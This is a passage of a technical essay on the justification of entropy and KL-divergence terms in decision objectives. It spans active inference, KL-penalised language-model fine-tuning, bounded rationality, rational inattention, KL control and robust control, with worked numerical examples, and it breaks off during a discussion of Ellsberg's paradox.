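Suppose an agent wants three outcomes with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. It can either produce the first outcome for certain or enter a lottery that yields one of the three with those probabilities. The table gives each option's score in nats, and lower is better.

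| Option | −⟨log p_des⟩ | Divergence | G if outcomes reveal the hidden state | G if outcomes are pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome for certain | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Lottery | 1.030 | 0 | 0 | 1.030 |

An agent with the evidence objective chooses the certain outcome, while one with the divergence objective chooses the lottery. An agent that minimises expected free energy chooses the lottery if its outcomes reveal a hidden state that varies, and the certain outcome if they are just noise. Gottwald and Braun stress that the preferred action can change even though the predicted outcomes stay the same. An agent that minimises expected free energy is therefore not simply trying to match its desired distribution.

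They also criticise how active inference turns these scores into choices. The theory puts the action probabilities p0(a)·exp(−G(a)) into a reference function and fits q to that function by minimising a free energy. In ordinary variational Bayes, the reference stays fixed while q changes. Here, G depends on the agent's predictions, which are part of q, so the reference changes during the optimisation. The divergence can then fall because the reference moved towards q, which makes it unclear what the minimum achieves.

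According to Gottwald and Braun, most active inference work avoids the problem by ignoring this dependence. It optimises beliefs separately for each action, then optimises the actions, so perception and action minimise two different free energies. This design is workable, but the theory's appeal was that both minimise the same one. A later version of active inference multiplies the model's predictions by p_des directly and keeps the reference fixed. Gottwald and Braun show that this is control as inference with log p_des as the reward.

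### Replies from active inference

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega, Friston and colleagues, 2020) unifies perception and action in a different way, using a single target for observations, beliefs and actions together. The target is both a model of the world and a statement of preferences. The agent fits it by changing its beliefs through perception and its observations through action. If actions are unrelated to observations under the target, the agent gets only a bonus for random actions. It seeks information as well if the target connects hidden variables with observations.

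This removes the inconsistency between the two free energies, but it doesn't explain why the agent should have a given target. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can describe any system whose behaviour has stabilised, because we can choose its actual behaviour as the target. Even an agent that always takes A then matches its target perfectly. They present the scheme as a way to compare objectives, and their paper contains no experiments.

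*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) defends expected free energy as a combination of Bayesian decision theory, which favours actions with low expected loss, and optimal experimental design, which favours informative observations. These theories give good reasons to care about outcomes and information, but neither requires an agent to choose between actions at random. In decision theory, information already has value to the extent that it improves later decisions. Any bonus for information beyond that needs its own justification, as does its weight.

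More recent work tries to derive expected free energy from a single ordinary free energy. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) does this by adding "epistemic priors", which favour informative actions and observations, to the agent's model. It presents the result as restoring one principle for planning and inference. In a later version of the paper, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) report that these priors produce information-seeking behaviour in experiments, and that when the environment is unpredictable, planning with policies, which can respond to events, works better than fixing a sequence of actions.

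*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) describes the drive for information as an entropy correction to the usual objective. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that good planning needs a second correction. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with both corrections did better than agents that lacked either one.

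The second correction matters for the defence of entropy because it exactly cancels the reward for random actions in the ordinary free energy. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) writes this correction as the entropy of each action given the previous state, added to the quantity that the agent minimises. The paper therefore keeps a form of inference but removes the policy's entropy bonus so that the agent can plan well.

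Their work also addresses only part of Gottwald and Braun's criticism. The agent now has one objective, but each epistemic prior is a function of q, so the reference still changes with q.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The case for matching is stronger when someone wants a varied set of outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) made this case for language models. Developers at the time commonly trained a model on a large body of text, then fine-tuned it to maximise a reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model. Korbak and colleagues thought few people understood the reason for the penalty.

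Without a KL penalty, the model that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite signs of it in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent it. Even if one text were the best, we wouldn't want a language model to produce only that text.

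With the KL penalty, the best model is the Boltzmann distribution p0(x)·exp(βU(x))/Z. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model p0 as the prior and the exponentiated reward in place of the likelihood. Fine-tuning then approximates a posterior, and the penalty helps define this target rather than being an addition to reward maximisation.

Korbak and colleagues support this by comparing methods. Maximising reward without minimising a divergence leads to collapse, while some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well. They conclude that minimising the divergence explains the success of fine-tuning. The comparison shows that a target can be useful, but not that it must have the Boltzmann form. One of their own example targets excludes every text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

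They also consider the objection that users of a translation or summarisation system want only the single best output. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Both replies are about what one can do with a distribution before choosing an output, and neither shows that the final choice should be random.

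Korbak (2024) argues in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that distribution matching is strictly more general than fine-tuning with a reward and a KL penalty. For example, a developer may want half of a model's biographies to be about women. No score for a single biography can express this goal on its own, because the score needed depends on how often the model already writes about women.

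### Loss of diversity

Later work supports the claim that training on reward alone reduces variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simple model with several good options and one bad one, two standard training methods without a KL penalty end up putting all the probability on a single option. An option that happens to come up more often gets more reward, which makes it more likely to come up again. When the good options are equally good, any mixture of them has the same expected reward, so expected reward alone doesn't explain this outcome.

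A KL penalty helps preserve diversity, but not always enough. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a penalised model cannot collapse, because every option keeps some probability, but that probability can be negligible when β is large. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity but lowers training accuracy. If the original model is weak, the penalty can also prevent it from learning.

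*ARMOR* (2026) measured divergence from the original model in both directions. A heavier penalty greatly reduced the reverse divergence, D(q‖p0), the one in the objective. The forward divergence, D(p0‖q), fell much more slowly, a sign that the model had dropped some of its earlier ways of reasoning.

For example, suppose the original model uses two methods equally often, and training reduces the second to 0.1 per cent. The reverse divergence is then 0.69 nats, and it cannot exceed log 2 however rare the second method becomes. The forward divergence is 2.76 nats and grows without limit as the method becomes rarer.

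*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends a forward penalty. In its experiments, models with a forward penalty kept several styles of solution, while models with a reverse penalty settled on one. On problems outside the training subject, the reverse-penalty models solved only about 85 per cent of those they could solve before. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics with a reverse penalty, probably because the forward one kept entropy higher than was useful. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither direction is sufficient, since large rewards can overwhelm a forward penalty too.

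The choice of target matters for forgetting too, as it did for Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how a forward divergence can make a model forget more when it is measured from a new task's target. *The Choice of Divergence* instead measures it from the original model, and this penalises the loss of old skills.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that a method can aim at a Boltzmann target and still lose variety if it minimises the reverse divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected reward itself and argues that the KL penalty only opposes its effect. It replaces the Boltzmann target by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads the policy to choose outcomes in proportion to their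 rewards. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the target probabilities are then 67, 33 and 0 per cent, compared with 67, 24 and 9 per cent under the Boltzmann target. Both policies match a target, so wanting variety isn't enough to establish that entropy is the right measure of it.

### Is a reward evidence?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood is the probability of something we have observed. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence by assuming that the model is optimal for that reward, which nobody has observed. The designer's choice of β also determines how strongly this assumption favours one text over another.

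A reward can be evidence in the ordinary sense if it describes how people judge texts. Suppose the original model writes texts A and B equally often, and a randomly chosen rater approves A 90 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. If we learn only that a rater approved a text, the probability that it was A is 60 per cent. If five raters judged it independently and all approved, the probability is 88 per cent. These probabilities follow the Boltzmann distribution, with the logarithm of the approval rate as the utility and the number of approvals as β.

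This gives the weight of the entropy term a clear meaning, but that meaning doesn't fit common practice. A penalty weight of 0.001 corresponds to a thousand independent approvals. The reward usually comes from one model trained on people's comparisons of texts, and consulting it a thousand times doesn't provide a thousand independent opinions. People also disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which raters agreed only 68 and 72 per cent of the time, and they acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

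Even with real raters, the right policy depends on what the developer wants. If the aim is to get the next text approved, the model should write A every time. The posterior is the right target if the developer wants the model's texts to resemble a collection of approved ones, with the same proportion of B.

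## Is the entropy term the price of deliberation?

An agent may want the best option and still fail to take it, because finding it takes effort. Ortega and Braun give the example of an antelope choosing an escape route from a predator. It would probably be eaten before it had compared every route. In their theory, information-theoretic bounded rationality, the agent wants utility, and the KL term represents the effort of deliberating rather than a taste for randomness or a target to match.

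The theory treats deliberation as a change from a default distribution p0, which the agent would choose from without thinking, to a distribution q, which it chooses from after thinking. The theory deducts D(q‖p0)/β units of utility for this change, so 1/β is the price of one nat.

Suppose the agent chooses among options A, B and C, with utilities 2, 1 and 0. Without deliberating, it would pick uniformly at random, for an expected utility of 1. When β is 1, the best q is the Boltzmann distribution, which raises expected utility to 1.575. Subtracting 0.266 nats for deliberation leaves a net gain of 0.309. Choosing A with certainty would raise expected utility to 2, but the deduction would be log 3, or 1.099, which would leave the agent worse off than if it had not deliberated.

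Deliberation can also be limited by a budget. Gottwald and Braun put an upper limit on D(q‖p0) and choose the β that meets it. In the example, a budget of 0.266 nats gives β = 1. With a budget of 1.099 nats or more, the agent always takes A and the entropy term has no effect. Fixing the budget instead of β changes how the agent responds to higher stakes. If all the utilities double, an agent with β fixed at 1 deliberates more, using 0.66 nats and taking A 87 per cent of the time, while an agent with a fixed budget of 0.266 nats still takes A only 67 per cent of the time.

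### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and Braun derive the form of the cost from three assumptions about narrowing down a set of possibilities:

- The cost depends only on the probability of the part that remains, given the set before the step.
- Narrowing down in two steps costs the same in total as doing it in one.
- Reaching a less probable part costs more.

Let f(p) be the cost of narrowing a set to a part with probability p. Two steps with probabilities p and r leave a part with probability pr, so the second assumption requires

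f(pr) = f(p) + f(r)

Narrowing eight equally likely possibilities to one takes three halvings, so f(1/8) is three times f(1/2). By the same reasoning, f(1/2ⁿ) is n times f(1/2) for every positive whole number n.

The third assumption settles the values in between, by a proof that Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, adapt from Claude Shannon's work on entropy. Take f(1/3). Five successive reductions to a third leave 1/243 of the original set, which is between seven halvings (1/128) and eight (1/256). So 5f(1/3) is between 7f(1/2) and 8f(1/2), and f(1/3) is between 1.4 and 1.6 times f(1/2). Twelve reductions to a third go slightly further than 19 halvings, which raises the lower limit to 1.583. Longer sequences close in on log 3/log 2, or 1.585. The only function that passes every such test is

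f(p) = −(1/β) log p

The 2010 paper applied these assumptions to utility instead of cost, assuming that more probable choices are more desirable and that gains in utility are additive. The same logarithm follows, but utility then only restates the agent's choice probabilities, so it can't explain them. The later cost-based version is a better starting point.

Getting from the cost of narrowing a set to a KL divergence takes another step. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) represents the default and final distributions as two sets, one inside the other. For example, the larger set might contain 300 points, 100 for each of the options A, B and C, and an agent that doesn't deliberate picks one at random. Deliberation keeps all the points for A, about 37 of those for B and about 14 of those for C. A random pick from the remaining points, about 150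 in total, follows the Boltzmann distribution for β = 1.

Halving the set in this way costs 0.691 nats, which is the sum of two parts. The first is the cost of narrowing the points within each option, which is 0 nats for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, or 0.425 on average under q. The second is D(q‖p0), which is 0.266. Ortega and colleagues then define each option's utility as a constant minus that option's own cost. With a constant of 2, the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

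So the divergence is only part of the total cost, and the rest is relabelled as utility. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, makes this step explicit by replacing each option's cost with an arbitrary number, and concludes that the divergence is an unavoidable tax on every choice. The axioms don't establish that much, because they are about the cost of a search, and the utility of food or money usually has nothing to do with how hard it was to find. Trading such a utility against D(q‖p0) needs a separate argument.

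### A molecule in a box

The physical argument for the logarithm starts with a single gas molecule that could be anywhere in a box held at constant temperature T. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, calculate the work needed to push in a piston until only a fraction p of the volume is left. The work is −kT log p, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume settles one yes-or-no question about where the molecule is, and takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A second halving takes the same amount.

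In their later paper, Ortega and Braun extend this to a coin, a door and a train, each with its own conversion rate between information and work. The extension is doubtful. Suppose we want a train to face north, and we check its direction before turning it. If it already faces north half the time, we have to turn it half the time. If it faces north only a quarter of the time, we have to turn it three quarters of the time. The average work rises by half, but under the logarithmic formula it should double. Brains and computers also use far more energy than the physical minimum, so the molecule example gives only a lower limit on the energy used in thinking.

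### Drawing options and keeping the best

An agent can behave roughly as the theory predicts without calculating a divergence. Ortega and Braun describe someone who draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps track of the highest number so far. If she has to stop after m draws, her choice is random even though she follows a fixed rule. The table compares the results for an urn containing A, B and C with the Boltzmann distribution that has the same average utility.

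| Draws | Best of the draws: A, B, C (%) | Average utility | Matching β | Boltzmann: A, B, C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 1.000 | 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| 2 | 55.6, 33.3, 11.1 | 1.444 | 0.72 | 58.1, 28.2, 13.7 |
| 3 | 70.4, 25.9, 3.7 | 1.667 | 1.24 | 72.8, 21.1, 6.1 |
| 5 | 86.8, 12.8, 0.4 | 1.864 | 2.09 | 87.8, 10.9, 1.3 |

The matching β rises with the number of draws, so Ortega and Braun interpret β as a measure of resources. The two distributions are similar but not equal, and Ortega and Braun prove that the difference shrinks exponentially as β and the number of draws grow together. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both distributions then put nearly all their probability on the best option. A policy that always took the best option would satisfy a bound of the same form.

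The match is exact when the options form a continuous range and an option's utility is the logarithm of the share of options that are no better than it. The best of m draws then follows a Boltzmann distribution with β = m − 1. But this utility depends only on an option's rank, not on how much better it is than the others.

Ortega and colleagues describe another procedure, rejection sampling, that gives the Boltzmann distribution exactly. The agent draws an option from p0 and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. Otherwise it draws again. At β = 1, it accepts A always, B 37 per cent of the time and C 14 per cent, and needs two draws on average. It never computes Z or an entropy, but it must know U*.

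The procedure works well on large problems because the number of draws depends on the distribution of utilities, not the number of options. Ortega and colleagues simulate a million options whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. At β = 10, the agent needs about 19 draws, compared with a million evaluations to check every option, and gets an average utility of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a random choice.

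But if draws are the scarce resource, the Boltzmann distribution isn't the best use of them. Someone who kept the best of 19 draws would average 0.90 in the same simulation. In the example with three options, suppose an agent always accepts A, accepts B half the time and never accepts C. It needs two draws on average, as the Boltzmann policy does, but its expected utility is 1.667 instead of 1.575. Its KL divergence is also higher, at 0.462 nats against 0.266, so the KL objective favours the Boltzmann policy even though the other policy gets more utility from the same number of draws, which are what the agent actually uses up.

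A cost per draw leads to a different objective, one with no entropy term. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, the balls are numbered from 1 to 10 and each draw costs 0.02. The best plan is to stop after about 35 draws, and any randomness in the result comes from which balls are drawn.

### The regress

The obvious way to allow for the effort of thinking, maximising utility minus a penalty for that effort, leads to an infinite regress. Subtracting the penalty creates a new optimisation problem, often a harder one, and solving that problem takes effort that needs its own penalty. Gottwald and Braun count this regress among the main conceptual problems of the theory.

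Ortega and colleagues reply that the agent simply tries to maximise utility, without weighing the resources that deliberation uses. It runs out of resources at a moment it could not foresee and has to act on what it has found. Only an outside observer describes the result as a compromise between utility and information. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes interrupted planning in the same way, then reinterprets the penalty as the work of an imaginary opponent.

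This reply stops the regress but gives up part of the defence. If the trade-off exists only in the observer's description, the agent has no reason to want entropy. The spread in q is the agent's remaining uncertainty about which option is best when the search stops, so an agent that discovered early that A was best would take A.

The objective can still guide somebody who designs an agent. An engineer who knows roughly how many resources computation uses can work out a good compromise in advance and build it into a machine that will make millions of choices. The engineer does this calculation only once, so there is no regress. But the calculation should be based on the resources the machine actually uses, which may not be proportional to a KL divergence. Gottwald and Braun compare the theory with thermodynamics and coding theory, which set limits on what any process can achieve without describing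 a process that reaches those limits.

### Rational inattention

So far the default has been fixed, but a closely related theory in economics lets the agent choose it too. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), Christopher Sims proposed that people respond slowly to economic news because they can take in only a limited amount of information, even when all of it is freely available.

In this theory, the state of the world s varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent's policy q(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, writes the objective with q(a), the agent's average choice distribution over all states, as the default. The average of D(q(a|s)‖q(a)) over states is the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action reveals about the state. Using q(a) is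 the cheapest choice of default, because for any other default p0

average of D(q(a|s)‖p0) = mutual information + D(q(a)‖p0)

The last term is zero only when p0 equals q(a). The best policy then satisfies two conditions at once:

q(a|s) = q(a) exp(βU(s,a))/Z(s), and q(a) = Σ p(s) q(a|s)

One can solve them by starting from any default that gives every action some probability, computing the policy for each state, averaging these policies to get a new default, and repeating. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory.

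Suppose a mechanic has to replace one of two parts, exactly one of which is faulty, and gets a utility of 1 for replacing the right one. Let β be 2. If each part is at fault half the time, the best policy is to inspect them just carefully enough to be right 88 per cent of the time, which takes 0.33 nats of information. But if one part is at fault 90 per cent of the time, the best policy is to replace that part without looking, and be right 90 per cent of the time. With a fixed uniform default, the mechanic would still inspect the parts and be right only 88 per cent of the time.

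An optimised default therefore removes much of the entropy that a fixed one produces. If A is the best of the three options on every occasion, the agent can make "always A" its default. The mutual information is then zero, and the agent gets the full utility of 2 with no penalty. The penalty affects the choice only when the best action varies and the agent has to find out which one it is. This is a more sensible account of deliberation, since a choice that always has the same answer doesn't require any.

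Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), derived these choice probabilities and used them as a foundation for the logit model, the economists' name for the Boltzmann form. The ordinary logit model follows when all the options look alike in advance. The agent treats exact duplicates as one option and divides its probability between them, so listing B twice no longer makes it more likely. The agent's own optimisation supplies a suitable reference distribution.

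### Pushing a system off its natural course

In KL control, which Emanuel Todorov developed in papers of 2006 and 2009, the default is how the system would move if nobody steered it, which is a physical fact rather than a habit. The controller chooses the probabilities of the system's next state directly and incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of those probabilities from the default ones.

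Suppose a drifting boat is equally likely to reach a harbour, with a value of 0, or some rocks, with a value of −2. At β = 1, the best controller raises the probability of reaching the harbour to 88 per cent. The expected value is then −0.238, and subtracting the steering penalty of 0.328 gives a total of −0.566.

Longer journeys are easy to solve in this framework. If V(s) is the best total from state s onwards and r(s) is the reward there, the quantity z(s) = exp(βV(s)) satisfies

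z(s) = exp(βr(s)) Σ p0(s′|s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it with linear algebra. Other control problems usually require searching for the best action in every state.

The penalty also has a physical meaning in some cases. If random disturbances follow a bell curve with variance σ², and steering shifts the average position by u, the divergence is u²/(2σ²). Engineers commonly assume a penalty of this form, proportional to the square of the push. As Ortega and Braun point out, the randomness here comes from the system's own motion, whereas a bounded agent can behave randomly even in a perfectly predictable world. KL control therefore gives a good reason for a KL penalty, but that reason doesn't involve the price of deliberation.

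### What people do when thinking is hard

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the theory by giving people combinatorial puzzles with different time limits. As the time limits got shorter, participants gradually fell back on choice patterns they had learned beforehand. The bounded-rational model accounted well for their choices, and by fitting it, Ortega and Stocker could estimate each person's utilities and resources separately.

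In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018) looked for the same effect in movement. They varied how long participants had to plan a pointing movement, and trained them on three different distributions of targets so that some targets became more familiar than others. Participants pointed less precisely when they had less time to plan, and more precisely at targets that came up often. Their performance was generally close to the best that the theory allows for a given amount of information processing.

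Both results support the idea that people learn a default from experience. A plain entropy bonus would predict that people under pressure choose more uniformly, but these participants returned to their habits. Any penalty that grows with distance from the default would also predict this, so the experiments give much less support to the KL divergence in particular.

Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh designed sharper tests in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023). Their participants looked at a screen of red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. Participants attended more closely when more was at stake. This fits the general idea that people weigh the effort of attention against its benefits, and it is evidence against the idea that they have a fixed amount of attention to use.

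The specific model based on Shannon's entropy did worse. It uses mutual information, which depends on the probabilities of the states and not on how similar they look. People find it harder to judge which colour is in the majority when the counts are close, but the Shannon model predicts that they will be as accurate with 51 red balls out of 100 as with 60 if the payoff depends only on the majority colour. The model also fixes how accuracy responds to incentives, since doubling the reward doubles the log odds of being right. For the mechanic with two equally suspect parts, doubling the reward from 1 to 2 at β = 1 should raise accuracy from 73 to 88 per cent. The model that best fitted Dean and Neligh's data allowed a more flexible response to incentives and let some states be harder to tell apart than others.

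### When thinking costs nats

Whether nats are the right unit for the effort of deliberation depends on how the agent deliberates. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, compare two ways of searching a list of, say, 1,000 names. If the names are in alphabetical order, we can open the list in the middle, discard half of it and repeat, which takes about ten looks. If they are in no order, we have to check them one at a time, which takes about 500 looks on average. Both searches remove 6.9 nats of uncertainty. A logarithmic measure of effort fits the ordered list, because each look halves the number of names left, but it greatly understates the effort of searching the unordered one.

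Random search is more like the unordered list. For the best of m draws from a continuous range, the divergence from the default is log m − (m − 1)/m. Ten draws give 1.4 nats, and another 90 add only 2.2. If every draw takes the same effort, the effort per additional nat keeps rising, so no single β can represent it.

A logarithmic cost suits some other processes better. Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a random walk, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds. Ortega and Braun note that the choice probabilities then have the Boltzmann form, and that the distance to the bounds determines β. When one option is clearly better, the average time to decide grows roughly in proportion to β, so β does measure a real resource here, namely time.

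Many cost functions besides those based on Shannon's entropy meet the basic requirement that they increase with certainty. Gottwald and Braun (2019) define an elementary computation as moving some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, and any cost function that rises with every such step is admissible. Unlike the alternatives, the KL divergence adds up over the stages of a decision.

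When we narrow eight equally likely options to one, the KL divergence is log 8 nats, whether we do it at once or in three halvings. The Pearson divergence, Σ (q(x) − p0(x))²/p0(x), is 7 if we do it at once but totals only 3 over the halvings. These Pearson figures are also the average number of draws that a random search would need, not counting the first draw at each stage. Splitting a decision into stages therefore saves draws, but the KL divergence doesn't reflect the saving. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the KL divergence may be the minimum effort required however cleverly one organises the search. If they are right, it is a lower bound on the effort of a decision, while the policy that an agent should follow depends on the effort its own methods require.

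A single number also cannot show how to balance several resources. Gottwald and Braun observe in their 2020 paper on free energy that the divergence depends only on the starting point and the result. It may stand in for time if only time varies. If an agent can save time by using more memory or power, we need to know how the agent works to say which combination is best.

In *The Neural Costs of Optimal Control*, Gershman and Wilson ask how a group of neurons should represent uncertainty about the world, given a fixed penalty for each neuron and a further penalty for each spike, or electrical pulse. Their objective contains an entropy term, which comes from approximating the logarithm of expected utility by a lower bound, and a separate term for the penalties on neurons and spikes. An agent's objective could therefore contain an entropy term that does not measure the resources its computation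 uses.

### Measuring the cost from behaviour

In his 2026 paper, Ortega no longer assumes that the KL divergence is the right penalty for deliberation. He treats it as one of a family that includes the Pearson divergence, and shows how to estimate an agent's penalty from its behaviour. We multiply the agent's utilities by a factor t, raise t gradually from 0 to 1, and score the choices made at each level with the original utilities. If the agent maximises utility minus a penalty from this family, the average score over all levels equals the score at t = 1 minus the penalty there.

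With the three options, a uniform default and β = 1, the scores rise from 1 at zero stakes to 1.165, 1.320, 1.458 and 1.575 at full stakes. The average along the whole path is 1.309, so the cost is 1.575 − 1.309 = 0.266, as before. The method needs no formula for the cost, but it assumes that the agent's choices are optimal for some cost of the right kind and that this cost does not change with the stakes.

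Ortega applies this to learning from data. The training sample corresponds to the state, and the learned model corresponds to the action. Letting the sample influence the model more strongly reduces the training loss but also exposes the learner to accidents of the sample. Ortega converts the information cost into units of loss, adds it to the training loss, and calls the total a certificate. If the training loss is 0.20 and the information cost is 0.05, the certificate is 0.25. He interprets the extra 0.05 as a hedge against misleading data, like an insurance premium.

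The expected loss on new data stays below the certificate only if the hedge is at least as large as the average distortion the sample causes, and checking this requires new data or knowledge of where the data come from. Ortega estimated the certificates of a small neural network and a simpler statistical method on an artificial regression task, so how well the approach works for large systems remains unclear.

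Ortega's analysis also conflicts with a common belief that a learner generalises better the less it depends on its sample. The mutual information measures how strongly the sample changes the output, but not whether the change helps, so a heavier penalty can remove useful dependence along with harmful dependence. He therefore does not single out any value of β as correct, and treats different values as different attitudes to hedging. Resource scarcity no longer determines the weight of entropy, as it did in his earlier work with Braun.

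## What changes when the agent distrusts its model of the world?

An older theory in economics protects an agent against a wrong model of the world, much as Ortega's hedge protects a learner against a misleading sample. Here the reference distribution p0 is the agent's model, and q is another way the world might behave. The agent chooses an action but not q. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust control and model uncertainty*, proposed judging each action by how it would turn out under the worst plausible q. Economists call the resulting ranking of actions multiplier preferences.

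### The worst case at a price

Imagine an opponent who picks q to make an action turn out badly, and who must pay the agent θ units of utility for every nat by which q diverges from p0. If U(x) is the action's payoff when the world is in state x, the action's value is

V = min over q of [Σ q(x) U(x) + θ D(q‖p0)]

When θ is large, the opponent can afford only small changes, so the agent mostly trusts its model. A small θ means deep distrust.

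The earlier identity for a reference distribution gives the minimum once we replace U with −U and β with 1/θ. The opponent's best choice is

q*(x) = p0(x) exp(−U(x)/θ)/Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) exp(−U(x)/θ)

and the identity becomes

Σ q(x) U(x) + θ D(q‖p0) = −θ log Z + θ D(q‖q*)

The last term is zero when q equals q*, so the value is

V = −θ log E[exp(−U/θ)]

where E is the average under the agent's own model. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a short proof of this formula.

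Suppose an action pays 2, 1 or 0, and the model gives each payoff probability 1/3. The average payoff is 1. With θ = 1, the opponent changes the probabilities to 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which lowers the average to 0.425. The divergence is 0.266 nats, so the cautious value is 0.425 + 0.266 = 0.691. An agent with this θ would prefer a sure payoff of 0.7 to the gamble.

### Fear of a wrong model or dislike of risk?

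Control engineers already knew the formula −θ log E[exp(−U/θ)] as the risk-sensitive criterion, which does not require the agent to doubt its model. An agent that trusts p0 completely but maximises the average of −exp(−U/θ) ranks actions in the same order as this criterion. Because −exp(−U/θ) flattens as U rises, a loss lowers the average more than an equal gain raises it. When θ is large compared with the spread of payoffs, the criterion is close to the mean payoff minus the variance divided by 2θ. For the gamble above with θ = 10, the exact formula and this approximation both give 0.967.

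*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) extends the equivalence to decisions made over time. It shows that the same cautious behaviour can come from making the agent more averse to risk, slanting its beliefs, or adding a malevolent opponent. Some of these versions are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret.

The slanted beliefs depend on the action, whereas an ordinary pessimist applies the same gloomy beliefs to every action. If a second action yielded 0, 1 and 2 in the same three states, the opponent would reverse the distorted probabilities.

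Hansen and colleagues also study an opponent with a fixed limit on divergence instead of a penalty for it. In the example, a limit of 0.266 nats leads to the same worst-case beliefs as θ = 1, and θ becomes the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. But the limit and the penalty can lead the agent to rank other actions differently. If all the payoffs double, the agent's value doubles from 0.425 to 0.850 under the limit but rises only from 0.691 to 0.956 under the penalty, because higher stakes make distortion more worthwhile for the penalised opponent.

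### The sign of β

In the deliberation theory, the agent subtracted D(q‖p0)/β and maximised over q. Here the opponent adds θ D(q‖p0) and minimises. Ortega and Braun cover both cases with one expression,

V = (1/β) log Σ p0(x) exp(βU(x))

by allowing β to be negative. Caution with a price of θ corresponds to β = −1/θ. The table applies the expression to the gamble that pays 2, 1 or 0.

| β for the outcomes | Distorted probabilities of 2, 1 and 0 (%) | Value | Attitude |
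|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0, 0, 100 | 0 | Expects the worst |
| −1 | 9, 24, 67 | 0.691 | Cautious |
| −0.1 | 30, 33, 37 | 0.967 | Slightly cautious |
| 0 | 33, 33, 33 | 1 | Trusts the model |
| 1 | 67, 24, 9 | 1.309 | Optimistic |
| ∞ | 100, 0, 0 | 2 | Expects the best |

The meaning of a positive β depends on who controls x. If the agent can choose among the three payoffs, 1.309 is the net value of choosing with limited deliberation. If chance decides, 1.309 is the value assigned by someone who believes that luck is on her side. The same optimism appeared when control as inference favoured a gamble with a very poor average payoff.

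Ortega and Braun give actions and observations separate values of β. When β is infinite for actions and zero for observations, the agent maximises expected utility. Making the β for observations negative gives risk-sensitive control, and taking it to minus infinity gives minimax control, in which the agent prepares for the worst outcome its model allows. A finite positive β for actions adds bounded rationality.

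Suppose the agent can take either the gamble or a sure payoff of 0.8. If it trusts its model and deliberates without limit, it takes the gamble. If β is −1 for observations, its caution makes the sure payoff the better option, and it takes that every time. If β is also 1 for actions, with a uniform default, its limited deliberation makes the choice random, and it takes the sure payoff only 53 per cent of the time.

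So we can't infer an agent's attitude to uncertainty from the presence of a KL term. In *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018) reverse the usual recommendation for the agent's own actions. Among policies with the same expected utility, they call the one with the least entropy risk-averse and the one with the most entropy risk-seeking.

### Ellsberg's urns

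Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox helps distinguish fear of a wrong model from dislike of risk. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they strictly prefer to bet on the urn with known contents.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows why expected utility cannot explain this. Someone who doesn't mind which colour they bet on in the unknown urn must consider the colours equally likely. A bet on red then has a one-half chance of winning from either urn, so the two bets should be equally good.

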